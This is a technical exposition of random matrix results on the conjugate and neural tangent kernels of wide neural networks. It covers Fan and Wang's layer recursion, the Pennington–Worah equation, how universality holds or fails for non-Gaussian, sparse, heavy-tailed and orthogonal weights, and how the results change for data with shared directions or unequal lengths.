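Fan and Wang's first theorem applies the linearisation repeatedly. Suppose that the network has L hidden layers of widths N₁, …, N_L, with n/N_ℓ approaching c_ℓ, and that the eigenvalues of XᵀX approach a distribution μ₀. Let K_ℓ be the conjugate kernel of layer ℓ. Its eigenvalue distribution approaches μ_ℓ, where

μ_ℓ = MP(c_ℓ) ⊠ ((1 − b²) + b²μ_{ℓ−1}).

The expression in brackets maps each eigenvalue x from the previous layer to (1 − b²) + b²x, which is the linearisation of Φ. MP(c_ℓ) is the Marchenko–Pastur law, and ⊠ is the free multiplicative convolution.

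Applying the formula a second time requires the first layer's outputs to be nearly orthogonal too, and Fan and Wang prove that they are. The inner product of two samples' outputs is approximately b²xᵢ·xⱼ, with a random error of order 1/√N₁ because it is an average over N₁ neurons. With high probability, the outputs satisfy the same four conditions, with ε and B multiplied by constants. These constants compound from layer to layer, so the theorem holds for a fixed number of layers.

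In the recursion, the mean of the eigenvalues stays at 1. At each layer, the linearisation multiplies their variance by b⁴, and the Marchenko–Pastur step adds c_ℓ. The table gives the results for 3,000 Gaussian samples in 1,000 dimensions and layers of 6,000 neurons, with every activation centred and scaled to mean square 1.

| Activation | b² | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
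| identity | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| arctan | 0.956 | 3 | 3.24 | 3.46 | 4.02 |
| ReLU | 0.733 | 3 | 2.11 | 1.64 | 1.17 |
| absolute value | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the last row, where b = 0, every μ_ℓ is the Marchenko–Pastur law whatever the data, so the bulk does not depend on the input's eigenvalues after the first layer. Pennington and Worah had conjectured this for Gaussian data after simulating networks of up to ten layers with piecewise linear activations ranging from the identity to the absolute value. In the tenth layer, the simulated eigenvalues approached the single-layer prediction only for the absolute value, where b = 0.

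Fan and Wang simulated the arctan case in the table with five hidden layers, and the eigenvalues at initialization agreed closely with the theory. The input has 2,000 zero eigenvalues because it consists of 3,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, so the eigenvalues of the first layer form two separate groups. Over the five layers the groups merged and the range of eigenvalues widened, in line with the growing variance. Arctan is 96 per cent linear in this sense, so the test is easier than one with ReLU. But a linear network would still have kept the 2,000 zeros, and in the simulation the small nonlinear part removed them.

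### The neural tangent kernel

Near-orthogonality simplifies the neural tangent kernel for a similar reason. With one hidden layer, each entry of the term that comes from the hidden weights is xᵢ·xⱼ times the average of aᵣ²σ′(wᵣ·xᵢ)σ′(wᵣ·xⱼ) over the neurons. For two different samples, this average is close to b², since the slopes at nearly independent inputs are nearly independent and each has mean b. The error in the average is small, and multiplying by xᵢ·xⱼ makes it smaller still, of order ε². That is the size of error that does not change the bulk. For i = j, the average is close to τ = E[σ′(ξ)²] and xᵢ·xᵢ is close to 1. The neural tangent kernel therefore has the same limiting eigenvalue distribution as

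K + b²XᵀX + (τ − b²)I.

With L hidden layers, Fan and Wang find the same eigenvalue distribution as for

K_L + Σ_ℓ b^(2(L−ℓ)) K_ℓ + r₊I, with r₊ = Σ_ℓ (τ^(L−ℓ) − b^(2(L−ℓ))),

where both sums run from ℓ = 0 to L − 1 and K₀ = XᵀX.

The eigenvalues of a sum of matrices depend on how their eigenvectors line up, so the μ_ℓ alone do not determine them. The kernels of successive layers are far from independent, because each layer takes the previous one as its input. Fan and Wang's second theorem handles this with a recursion for the traces of combinations of all the K_ℓ, where each layer adds one fixed-point equation with a unique solution. Solving the equations numerically took a few seconds per curve on a laptop, and the time does not depend on the size of the network.

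The multiple of the identity pushes the whole bulk away from zero. In the five-layer arctan simulation, r₊ is about 2.6, and Fan and Wang observed the predicted gap between zero and the eigenvalues. While the kernel stays close to its initial value, gradient descent with small steps reduces the error along each eigenvector at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue. A bulk well above zero therefore means that almost no direction is very slow to learn. But the theorems only describe networks before training, and the eigenvalues can change a good deal during training.

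### Gaussian data and the Pennington–Worah equation

For Gaussian W and X, Pennington and Worah derived a quartic equation for the Stieltjes transform of the eigenvalues. They used the moment method, which computes the average trace of every power of the matrix by counting the contributing graphs. Fan and Wang recovered the equation as a special case of their recursion.

Write t = 1 − c − czm, with c = n/N and m = m(z). The equation for the bulk of K, with the linearised Φ inserted, says that m is the average of

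1/(t[(1 − b²) + b²x] − z)

over the eigenvalues x of XᵀX. When X has independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d, these eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law with ratio q = n/d. Its Stieltjes transform m₀ satisfies

qwm₀² − (1 − q − w)m₀ + 1 = 0

at any point w. The average above equals m₀(w)/(b²t) with w = (z − (1 − b²)t)/(b²t). Substituting m₀ = b²tm into the quadratic and rearranging gives

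1 + zm = (1 − b²)u + b²u/(1 + qb²u), where u = tm = (1 − c − czm)m.

This is the Pennington–Worah equation in the notation used here. Multiplying out the fraction produces a term in u², and u is quadratic in m, so the equation has degree four in m.

The first term on the right-hand side comes from the noise and the second from the linear part. If b = 0, only the first term is left, and the equation reduces to the quadratic for the Marchenko–Pastur law. If b = 1, the activation is linear, and the equation becomes a cubic that describes a product of two Gaussian matrices.

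With as many samples as input dimensions, four neurons per sample and z = −1, the equation gives m ≈ 0.531 for the centred absolute value, 0.584 for ReLU and 0.634 for the identity. The first value agrees with the earlier example of orthogonal samples.

The result depends on the activation only through its mean square and b². The mean square is 1 here, and for a centred activation with a different mean square η, 1 − b² becomes η − b². In the expansion of Φ, the squares of the other Hermite coefficients multiply ρ², ρ³ and higher powers off the diagonal, which are negligible. On the diagonal they all multiply 1, so only their sum, η − b², matters. Pennington and Worah tested this by simulating the training error with a new random activation function each time, fixing only the ratio of η to b², and the results matched the predicted curves.

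If neurons use different activations, each neuron has its own pair of numbers, and Adlam and colleagues show that the averages of these numbers across neurons do not determine the answer. Their formula has a separate denominator for each activation, like the 1 + δ of the single-activation case. They found that a mixture of activations can achieve lower training and test errors than the best single activation.

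### Which data qualify

The data need not be Gaussian, and the pixels or coordinates of a sample need not be independent. Fan and Wang prove a general criterion. Suppose that the samples are independent, with mean 0 and average squared length 1, that d is at least a constant times n, and that convex Lipschitz functions of √d·xᵢ concentrate in the way that Talagrand proved for independent bounded entries. Then X satisfies the four conditions with ε of order √(log n / d), except with a probability that falls faster than any chosen power of 1/n. In the proportional regime this ε is far below n^(−1/4). The criterion applies to these kinds of data:

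- Gaussian samples with any covariance matrix Σ of trace 1 whose largest eigenvalue is at most a constant times 1/n. The coordinates may be correlated, but no direction may carry much more than its share of the variance.
- Samples of the form √d·xᵢ = f(zᵢ), where f is a Lipschitz function and the entries of zᵢ are independent and satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, a condition that Gaussian and uniform variables meet. The output of a fixed generator network fed with Gaussian noise is an example, if its Lipschitz constant does not grow with d and its outputs have the right mean and length.
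- Samples whose coordinates are independent random signs divided by √d. Random signs caused trouble as weights, because the proof needed concentration for nonlinear functions of them. As data they only have to give the right lengths, inner products and singular values, and convex concentration is enough for that.

Certain Gaussian mixtures with several classes also satisfy these assumptions, but the bound on ‖X‖ limits how far apart the classes can be. Two samples from the same class share the class mean, so their inner product is about the squared length of that mean. If a class contains half the samples, ‖X‖² is at least about n/2 times this squared length, so the length of the mean is at most a constant times 1/√n.

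Adlam and colleagues require smaller inner products than Fan and Wang do, of order at most d^(−0.49), but do not assume a bound on ‖X‖.

In all these cases the limit depends on the dataset only through the eigenvalues of XᵀX. Two datasets with the same μ₀ give the same bulk at every layer, even if one consists of Gaussian vectors and the other of generated images.

Data with one dominant direction are common and violate these assumptions. Suppose overall brightness accounts for a tenth of the variance in a set of 3,000 images. Typical inner products are then around 0.1 however large d is, and ‖X‖² is at least about 300. As n grows, the inner products don't shrink and ‖X‖² grows at least in proportion to n, so both assumptions fail. Fan and Wang had this problem with photographs and removed the ten leading principal components before comparing the data with the theory.

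## Do the results change when the weights are not Gaussian?

The results mostly stay the same if the weights are independent and have light tails and each sample is spread over many coordinates. A neuron's input w·x is then close to Gaussian even though the weights are not, so the expected kernel Φ, the only place where the calculation needs Gaussian weights, hardly changes. The results do change if a few coordinates dominate a sample, if a few weights dominate a neuron, or if the weights of different neurons depend on one another.

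### Exchanging one weight at a time

Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg proved the central limit theorem in 1922 by replacing random variables with Gaussian ones one at a time. The same method applies to a neuron's sum w·x = Σₖ wₖxₖ, where the weights are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. We replace w₁ with a standard Gaussian g₁, then w₂ with g₂, and so on. For a smooth function F whose third derivative never exceeds M in absolute value, we examine how much each replacement changes the average of F(w·x).

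Let S be the sum of all the terms except the k-th. Taylor's formula gives

F(S + wₖxₖ) = F(S) + wₖxₖF′(S) + ½wₖ²xₖ²F″(S) + remainder,

where the remainder is at most M|wₖxₖ|³/6. Since S is independent of both wₖ and gₖ, which have the same mean and variance, the first three terms have the same average before and after the exchange. Only the remainders differ, so the exchange costs at most

(M/6)(E|w|³ + E|g|³)|xₖ|³.

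For a sample x with Euclidean norm 1, the sum of |xₖ|³ is at most the largest |xₖ|, because the squares add up to 1. The total error is therefore at most a constant times the largest |xₖ|. This bound is of order 1/√d when every coordinate is ±1/√d, but it does not shrink as d grows when x has a single nonzero coordinate.

With F = cos, random signs as weights and a flat sample x in 100 dimensions, the bound is 0.043. The averages are 0.6060 for signs and 0.6065 for Gaussian weights. The gap is much smaller than the bound because signs are symmetric, so the third-order terms average to zero and the error is of order Σₖ xₖ⁴, here 0.01. If x has only one nonzero coordinate, the sign average is cos(1) ≈ 0.540 and the gap is 0.066.

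An entry of Φ involves two samples, so the exchange has to handle w·xᵢ and w·xⱼ together. Balasubramanian and Ross (2025), in *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove such a bound for any number of samples using a related technique, Stein's method. Coordinate k contributes the cube of the sum of its absolute values over all the samples involved. For two flat samples, the total is of order 1/√d. For all n samples at once, it is of order n³/√d, which is useless when n is comparable to d, but the kernel needs only pairs. Activations with a kink, such as ReLU, must first be replaced by smooth approximations, which weakens the bound.

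### When the fourth moment matters

The activation t² shows exactly what happens when a sample is not spread out. Expanding the fourth power of w·x for a sample of length 1, and writing m₄ for the fourth moment E[w⁴], gives

E[(w·x)⁴] = 3 + (m₄ − 3) Σₖ xₖ⁴.

This is the diagonal entry of Φ. It equals 3 for every sample when the weights are Gaussian (m₄ = 3), and 3 − 2Σₖ xₖ⁴ when they are random signs (m₄ = 1). The table gives this entry for samples spread evenly over different numbers of coordinates. The Student-t distribution in the last row has 7 degrees of freedom and is scaled to variance 1.

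| Weights | m₄ | 1 coordinate | 2 coordinates | 10 coordinates | 784 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random signs | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.997 |
| uniform | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.88 | 2.998 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Student-t | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.003 |

Nearly orthogonal samples can still be concentrated. Let n = d and let X be the identity matrix, so that each sample has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, as in the usual encoding of categories. The samples are exactly orthogonal and satisfy all four of Fan and Wang's conditions, and WX is just W. With the centred absolute value, scaled to mean square 1, Gaussian weights give the Marchenko–Pastur law. With random-sign weights, every hidden output is (1 − 0.798)/0.603 ≈ 0.335, so every entry of K is about 0.112. All but one of its eigenvalues are then zero, and a network with these features could fit only constant labels.

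If a d × d matrix with ±1 entries and orthogonal columns exists, the samples can be rotated until they are flat, and the bulk then returns to the Marchenko–Pastur law as d grows. With Gaussian weights, the rotation makes no difference.

The fourth moment of the weights can matter even for spread-out data, though it affects only a few eigenvalues in that case. Louart and colleagues tested this with the activation 1 − t²/2 on two classes of Gaussian samples with mean zero. In the first class, half the coordinates had variance 1/d and the other half had variance 4/d. In the second class, the halves were swapped. All samples therefore had nearly the same length, and any two were nearly orthogonal.

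The part of Φᵢⱼ that depends on the classes is

¼[2(xᵢ·xⱼ)² + (m₄ − 3) Σₖ xₖᵢ²xₖⱼ²].

Both (xᵢ·xⱼ)² and the sum over k average 8.5/d for two samples from the same class and 4/d for samples from different classes. The bracket therefore averages (m₄ − 1) times 8.5/d or 4/d, which is zero in both cases for random signs. This happens because (w·x)² equals Σₖ wₖ²xₖ² plus cross terms. With random signs every wₖ² is 1, so Σₖ wₖ²xₖ² is the squared length of x, which does not distinguish the classes. The squares of Gaussian weights vary, so some neurons put more weight on the first half of the coordinates than on the second.

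Louart and colleagues used 512 neurons and 1,024 training samples in 256 dimensions. At this size, the class difference adds about 2.25(m₄ − 1) to the eigenvalue of Φ along the direction that separates the classes, which is 4.5 for Gaussian weights, 9 for Student-t weights and 0 for random-sign weights. In the simulation, Φ had an isolated eigenvalue whose eigenvector showed a class pattern with Gaussian weights, but not with random-sign weights. With labels of ±1, always predicting zero gives a test error of 1. Random-sign weights never got below 1 at any ridge penalty, Gaussian weights got slightly below it, and Student-t weights did much better than Gaussian ones.

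The bulk of the spectrum is the same in all these cases, because the entries of Φ for two weight distributions differ by order 1/d, so the squared Frobenius norm of the difference, divided by n, tends to zero. However, one eigenvalue did change, and the classifier relied on it.

This example conflicts with a stronger universality theorem. Tiomoko Ali, Liao and Couillet (2021), in *Random matrices in service of ML footprint*, consider Gaussian mixtures and centre the expected kernel by subtracting its row and column means. Their theorem states that the centred kernel approaches, in operator norm, a matrix that is the same for all independent weights with mean 0, variance 1 and a bounded fourth moment. The two-class mixture above satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but by the formula for Φ, the centred kernels for sign and Gaussian weights are about 4.5 apart at n/d = 4, however large the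 matrices are. One can check that formula by direct expansion, so the theorem must need a further condition on the class covariances.

Their simulation could not have exposed the problem because it compared Gaussian and Student-t weights on classes whose covariances were multiples of the identity. For such classes, the sum Σₖ xₖᵢ²xₖⱼ² is nearly the same for all pairs (i, j), and the centring removes it.

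Tiomoko Ali and colleagues' practical proposal worked on real images. They replaced the weights with the values −c, 0 and c, and the activation with a step function with outputs −1, 0 and 1. They chose the thresholds to match the linear and quadratic parts of the original activation. With 50,000 features and 90 per cent of the weights equal to zero, the test error for telling handwritten sevens from nines was virtually the same as with Gaussian weights and the cosine and sine activations. These sparse weights have a fourth moment, m₄, of 10, so a large change in m₄ need not matter for a given task.

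### Independent weights and independent data

If the entries of the data matrix are themselves independent random numbers with light tails, no sample is likely to have a dominant coordinate. Benigni and Péché proved universality of the bulk in this setting. Their assumptions, for data entries multiplied by √d, are these:

- The weights are independent with a common distribution of mean 0, and so are the data entries.
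- For some α > 1, the probability that an entry exceeds t in absolute value is at most exp(−ϑt^α), with a constant ϑ > 0. Bounded and Gaussian variables qualify, but Student-t variables do not.
- The activation has mean 0 under a Gaussian input, which only removes one large eigenvalue.
- On every large enough interval [−A, A], the r-th derivative of the activation is at most CA^(cr), with constants C and c.
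- The matrices grow in the proportional regime.

The eigenvalue distribution then converges, with probability one, to the solution of the Pennington–Worah equation. The limit depends on the weights and data only through their variances. For odd activations, the largest eigenvalue also converges to the edge of the bulk. This is consistent with the mixture example, because the fourth moment acts through the quadratic part of the activation, which odd functions don't have.

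The condition on the derivatives is very restrictive, because the bound as written implies that the Taylor series of the activation converges everywhere. The series of the sine does, but the series of tanh around zero converges only up to π/2. Yet Benigni and Péché list tanh and the sigmoid among the functions that their theorem covers.

The proof computes the average of tr Kʳ for each whole number r. The case r = 2 already shows why the fourth moment drops out. Writing out the trace gives

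(1/n) tr K² = (1/(nN²)) Σ σ(w_r·xᵢ) σ(w_r·xⱼ) σ(w_s·xᵢ) σ(w_s·xⱼ),

where the sum runs over neurons r and s and samples i and j. Draw each neuron and each sample as a point, and each factor as an edge between them. Every term is then a closed walk of four steps, from r to i to s to j and back to r. The terms fall into four groups, according to which points coincide. Suppose that σ has mean 0 and mean square 1.

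| Walk | Number of terms | Average of each term | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| different neurons, same sample | about N²n | about 1 | 1 |
| same neuron, different samples | about Nn² | about 1 | n/N |
| different neurons, different samples | about N²n² | about b⁴/d | b⁴n/d |
| same neuron, same sample | Nn | a constant | tends to 0 |

The mean of the squared eigenvalues is therefore 1 + n/N + b⁴n/d. For ReLU with 3,000 samples, 1,000 dimensions and 6,000 neurons, this gives a variance of 0.5 + 0.537 × 3 ≈ 2.11, which matches the value found earlier from Fan and Wang's recursion. The fourth moment of the weights affects the third row through a correction of order 1/d to each Φᵢⱼ. The squared correction is of order 1/d², so its total contribution is of order n/d² and vanishes.

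For higher powers, Benigni and Péché expand the activation as a polynomial. A factor such as (w·x)^k is a sum over k choices of an input coordinate. Every weight and data entry has mean zero, so a term averages to zero unless each of its entries occurs at least twice. Only the terms with the most freely chosen coordinates survive in the limit. In these terms, the coordinates inside each factor pair off with each other, and each pair contributes only a variance. For a walk that forms a single long cycle, one coordinate in each factor stays unpaired and is the same around the whole cycle, which produces a power of b². A fourth moment appears only when two pairs share the same coordinate. Such a term has one fewer coordinate to choose freely from the d possible values, so it is smaller by a factor of order 1/d.

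The graphs that remain are cactus graphs, made of cycles that touch at single points and share no edges. Each cycle of two edges contributes the mean square of the activation, and longer cycles contribute powers of b². Counting the graphs gives all the moments, and hence the Pennington–Worah equation. Benigni and Péché used the same method to prove Pennington and Worah's conjecture that the Marchenko–Pastur law persists through every layer when b = 0. Their proof covers bounded activations and does not require Gaussian weights.

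### Heavy-tailed and very sparse weights

Even when the sample is flat, a neuron's input w·x may not be Gaussian if the weights are uneven. Suppose each weight is ±√(d/4) with probability 4/d and zero otherwise. Each weight has variance 1, but only about four per neuron are nonzero, however large d is. The input is therefore a sum of about four terms, too few to expect a Gaussian. The average of |w|³ is √d/2, so the bound on the Lindeberg exchange over a flat sample stays above M/12 instead of shrinking as d grows.

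Sparse weights also correlate neurons. With as many neurons as input dimensions, about four neurons use each coordinate, and a typical neuron shares an input with about sixteen others. If two neurons share one of their four inputs, their weighted sums have correlation ±1/4 over random data. For two neurons with Gaussian weights in 10,000 dimensions, the correlation is about 0.01, and the cubic parts of their outputs have a correlation of about 0.01³, or one in a million. With the sparse weights, the cubic parts have a correlation of 1/64 in absolute value, which does not shrink as the network grows, so the replacement by a linear part plus noise fails.

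Guionnet and Piccolo (2025), in *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights*, analyse such sparse weights together with symmetric α-stable ones. An α-stable distribution is Gaussian when α = 2 and has infinite variance when α < 2, with α = 1 giving the Cauchy distribution. The sum of d independent copies has the same distribution as one copy multiplied by d^(1/α), so Guionnet and Piccolo scale the weights by d^(−1/α) instead of d^(−1/2). For α < 2, the few largest weights make up a large part of the sum, and neurons become correlated when their largest weights fall on the same coordinate.

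Guionnet and Piccolo assume a smooth, bounded, odd activation and independent symmetric data entries, all of whose moments are finite. In the proportional regime, every moment of the conjugate kernel's eigenvalue distribution then converges to a fixed number. They prove that the distribution itself converges for α-stable weights with Gaussian data, and for the sparse weights with any data that meet these assumptions. The limit depends on the distribution of the data as well as that of the weights, so two datasets with the same variance can lead to different limits. Their formulas for the moments are sums over graphs, and they give no explicit equation like Pennington and Worah's.

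All moments of the limit are finite, although the weights may not have a finite variance, because the activation is bounded and a huge input to a neuron cannot produce a huge output. Guionnet and Piccolo nevertheless conjecture that the limit has no largest eigenvalue. They simulated a network with 6,500 neurons on 10,000 Gaussian samples in 10,000 dimensions, with the arctan activation and several values of α. The eigenvalues were widely spread for small α and became more concentrated as α increased towards 2.

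Universality can still hold within a class of heavy-tailed weights. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-/light-tailed infinitely wide neural networks* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) studies deep networks with bounded activations as their widths go to infinity and the number of samples stays fixed. The chance that a weight exceeds t falls like t^(−α), up to a slowly varying factor. With a suitable scaling, the inputs to the neurons of each later layer converge to independent α-stable variables, as they would if the weights were exactly α-stable. If the weights have finite variance, the limit is Gaussian.

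The independent limits are consistent with the correlations that Guionnet and Piccolo found because Jung and colleagues consider a fixed set of neurons. The chance that two given neurons share a dominant input vanishes as the previous layer gets wider. But the eigenvalues of K depend on all N neurons, and each neuron remains correlated with a few others.

### Gaussian limits for deep networks

Several groups have measured how fast a deep network with finite-variance weights approaches a Gaussian process as its width grows, with the number of samples and the input dimension fixed. In this limit, the outputs on any finite set of samples are jointly Gaussian, and their covariance is the expected kernel, computed layer by layer.

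Balasubramanian and Ross measure the error with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the largest difference between a 1-Lipschitz function's averages under the two distributions. They require a Lipschitz activation, such as ReLU, and slightly more than four finite moments for the hidden weights. If all moments are finite and every hidden layer has width of order N, the distance is at most of order N^(−(1/6)^h + ε) for h hidden layers and any ε > 0. Ignoring ε and the constants, the bound at width 1,000 is 0.32 for one hidden layer, 0.83 for two and 0.97 for three. Halving the bound for two hidden layers would require a network about 69 billion times as wide.

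These figures come from the method of proof and do not show that deep networks converge this slowly. Balasubramanian and Ross first compare averages of very smooth functions, then extend the result to general Lipschitz functions by smoothing them, which divides the exponent by three. Another step halves the exponent, and both reductions happen at every layer. They expect the best possible rate to be N^(−1/2). Their method gives a slower rate but does not require the covariance matrix of the limit to be invertible.

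Giovagnini, Kotitsas and Romito (2026), in *Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the Lindeberg exchange one layer at a time, starting from the output. Applying it directly to a hidden layer fails because the layer's input is a vector with N coordinates, and the standard bound for vectors has a factor of N³, which outweighs its factor of 1/√N. Starting from the output avoids this problem because, when they exchange a hidden layer, the layer above it already has Gaussian weights of size about 1/√N. Averaging over these weights reduces each neuron's effect on the output to order 1/N. Exchanging one neuron's weights then adds an error of about N^(−1/2) × 1/N, so the total error for all N neurons is about N^(−1/2).

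The averaging uses Gaussian integration by parts, which turns each factor of a Gaussian weight into an additional derivative. The number of derivatives doubles with each layer, from three to six to twelve. Without biases, their theorem therefore requires the activation to have 3·2^(h−1) bounded derivatives, a condition that tanh satisfies but ReLU does not. Their main bound covers one sample at a time and uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is at least as large as Wasserstein-1.

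| Hidden layers | Exponent of 1/N, Balasubramanian and Ross | Exponent of 1/N, Giovagnini and colleagues | Derivatives the latter require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/36 | 1/8 | 6 |
| 3 | 1/216 | 1/8 | 12 |

The introduction of *Universality in Deep Neural Networks* gives a rate of about N^(−1/4), but the bound in its theorems works out to N^(−1/8) for two or more hidden layers. If every neuron also has a Gaussian bias, a random number added to its input, three bounded derivatives are enough at any depth. Giovagnini and colleagues then obtain a rate of N^(−1/2) in the Wasserstein-1 distance.

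Neither group replaces non-Gaussian weights in the first layer with Gaussian ones. Giovagnini and colleagues assume that the first layer is Gaussian, while Balasubramanian and Ross keep its distribution in their formula for the limit. When the input dimension is fixed, w·x is a sum of a fixed number of terms, so widening the network does not make it more Gaussian. The one-coordinate counterexample therefore still holds at infinite width. With the scaled absolute value as the activation, a sample with a single nonzero coordinate has a diagonal kernel entry of 0.112 if the first-layer weights are random signs and 1 if they are Gaussian.

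### Orthogonal weights

All these results assume that the neurons have independent weights, which an orthogonal initialisation violates while leaving each neuron almost unchanged. Suppose N = d and W is chosen at random among the matrices with WᵀW = N·I. Each row is then uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d, so w·x is nearly Gaussian for every sample, even one with a single nonzero coordinate, and the expected kernel is nearly the same as for Gaussian weights. But for a linear network K is exactly XᵀWᵀWX/N = XᵀX, with none of the Marchenko–Pastur noise that independent Gaussian weights add. If the samples are also orthogonal and n = d, every eigenvalue of K equals 1, whereas Gaussian weights spread the eigenvalues from 0 to 4. The leave-one-out argument does not apply because the other N − 1 rows determine the last one up to its sign.

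The difference grows with depth. *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli, 2017) studies a network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. For L layers, the Jacobian is a product of L weight matrices and L diagonal matrices containing the activation's slopes. During training, backpropagation multiplies error signals by closely related products. If all the Jacobian's singular values are close to 1, a property called dynamical isometry, the signals nearly keep their size in every direction.

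Suppose the weights are scaled so that the squared singular values of the input-output Jacobian average 1. Free probability, the theory behind the free convolution in Fan and Wang's recursion, gives their variance as a sum over the layers. In each layer, a square Gaussian weight matrix adds 1 and an orthogonal one adds 0. If the activation has slope 1 on a fraction p of the neurons and slope 0 on the rest, the diagonal matrix of its slopes adds (1 − p)/p. The total variance over L layers is L/p for Gaussian weights and L(1 − p)/p for orthogonal ones. For ReLU, p is 1/2, so at a depth of 200 the variance is 400 with Gaussian weights and 200 with orthogonal ones. For hard tanh, which is the identity cut off at −1 and 1, a suitable scale of the weights and biases can bring p arbitrarily close to 1. At the same depth, the variance then approaches 200 with Gaussian weights and 0 with orthogonal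 ones.

| Activation | p | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| hard tanh | 0.995 | 201 | 1 |
| ReLU | 0.5 | 400 | 200 |

With Gaussian weights, the largest squared singular value grows linearly with depth in linear, ReLU and hard tanh networks. In a linear network with L layers, it is (L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L, which is 4 for one layer and about 545 for 200 layers. Orthogonal weights prevent this growth in linear networks and nearly prevent it in hard tanh networks, but they do not prevent it in ReLU networks.

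The dependence between the weights causes this effect, since changing the distribution of independent weights does not produce it. Pastur and Slavin (2020) proved in *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks* that, for matrices of this kind, independent weights with mean 0 and a finite fourth moment give the same limiting eigenvalue distribution as Gaussian weights.

Pennington and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects training. They trained networks with 200 layers of 400 neurons on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tuned the learning rate separately for each combination of activation, initialisation and optimiser. Orthogonal weights gave a large advantage over Gaussian ones for a tanh network whose weights were scaled to keep most neurons in the nearly linear range. For ReLU, and for tanh with larger weights, the advantage was negligible,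 as the theory predicted. The fastest orthogonal tanh network learned several orders of magnitude faster than the ReLU networks, and the ranking was the same for all four optimisers. The networks had no skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so change the Jacobian.

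## What breaks when the data are not nearly orthogonal?

Changing the distribution of the weights mostly did not change the bulk of K, but changing the data can have a larger effect. The linear formula for Φ requires that the samples have nearly equal lengths and small inner products, and that their number stay well below the square of the input dimension. Violating each condition has a different effect.

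### Directions that all samples share

Fan and Wang tested their theorems on 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, with an input dimension of 3,072 and five hidden layers of 10,000 neurons. They centred each image and scaled it to length 1. Most inner products between images lay between −0.5 and 0.5, compared with −0.02 and 0.02 for Gaussian data of the same size. They then removed the ten leading principal components, the directions along which the images vary most, and the range narrowed to about −0.2 to 0.2. The theorem requires ε·n^(1/4) to be small, but with ε = 0.2 it is about 1.7. The eigenvalues of both kernels still matched the theory closely.

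Without the removal, the conjugate kernel still matched at every layer, but the neural tangent kernel did not. Fan and Wang concluded that their approximation of the neural tangent kernel is sensitive to large low-rank changes in X. The formulas for the two kernels explain this difference between them.

Suppose that all samples share one unit direction u:

xᵢ = √p u + √(1 − p) zᵢ,

where the zᵢ have length 1, are nearly orthogonal to one another and are orthogonal to u. Every pair of samples now has an inner product close to p. For a centred activation, Φᵢⱼ is the series F(ρ) = ζ₁²ρ + ζ₂²ρ² + … evaluated at ρ = xᵢ·xⱼ. Expanding it around p gives

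Φᵢⱼ ≈ F(p) + F′(p)(1 − p) zᵢ·zⱼ.

The constant F(p) adds one very large eigenvalue but does not change the bulk. The rest looks like the linear formula, with the slope F′(p) in place of b², the slope at zero.

| Activation | b² | F′(0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| arctan | 0.956 | 0.963 |
| ReLU | 0.734 | 0.852 |
| absolute value | 0 | 0.443 |

For arctan, the activation in Fan and Wang's Gaussian simulation, the slope changes by less than 1 per cent. In a second CIFAR-10 experiment they used a multiple of tanh(t/2), and the bulk of the conjugate kernel matched the theory before training even though the kernel's largest eigenvalue was about 500. Both functions are odd, so ζ₂ = 0 and small values of p hardly affect the slope. ReLU would be a harder test, and for the absolute value the bulk would depend on the data.

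A further problem arises in the neural tangent kernel, where each entry of the hidden-weight term is xᵢ·xⱼ times an average over the N neurons. For two different samples, this average has a random error of order 1/√N. When the samples are nearly orthogonal, xᵢ·xⱼ is small enough to make these errors negligible.

When the data share a direction, the factor is about p, and the errors remain. By the Frobenius norm calculation used for Φ, they shift the eigenvalues by a mean square of order p²n/N, which does not shrink as the matrices grow. Part of the term that should have been (τ − b²)I therefore has eigenvalues that spread out instead of being equal. The conjugate kernel has random errors of the same size, but the Marchenko–Pastur step already accounts for them.

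Depth makes this worse. In the five-layer arctan network, the first layer's weights contribute τ⁵ − b¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 to the coefficient of the identity, compared with τ − b² ≈ 0.16 for a single hidden layer.

### Samples of unequal length

Most models in random matrix theory generate each sample by applying a fixed linear map to a vector of independent entries. *Concentration of Measure and Spectra of Random Matrices* (El Karoui, 2009) pointed out that such models force all samples to have nearly the same length and be nearly orthogonal. El Karoui advised practitioners to plot histograms of the lengths of their samples and the angles between them before relying on the Marchenko–Pastur equation.

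Stock returns are likely to fail this check. In a crash many stocks fall on the same day, so that day's vector of returns is large in many coordinates at once. Elliptical distributions model this with a random scale:

xᵢ = Rᵢgᵢ,

where gᵢ is a Gaussian vector with independent entries of variance 1/d, and Rᵢ is an independent random number with E[R²] = 1. These samples have the same mean and covariance as Gaussian ones, but XᵀX has different eigenvalues. Given the scales, each row of X is a Gaussian vector with a diagonal covariance matrix whose entries are Rᵢ²/d. XᵀX is therefore a sample covariance matrix with population eigenvalues R₁², …, Rₙ², and with q = n/d its Stieltjes transform solves

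m(z) = E[1 / ((1 − q − qzm(z))R² − z)].

This is the equation for the bulk of K, with R² in place of the eigenvalues of Φ. The eigenvalue distribution it describes has variance q + Var(R²). If R² is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability and n = d, the variance is 1.64, compared with 1 for Gaussian data. El Karoui proved a limit of this type for general covariance matrices and for any gᵢ whose Lipschitz functions concentrate.

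The eigenvalue distribution still settles to a fixed limit as the matrices grow. For the d × d matrix Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ and a point z with imaginary part v > 0, El Karoui proved that

P(|m(z) − E m(z)| > t) ≤ 4 exp(−t²d²v²/(16n)).

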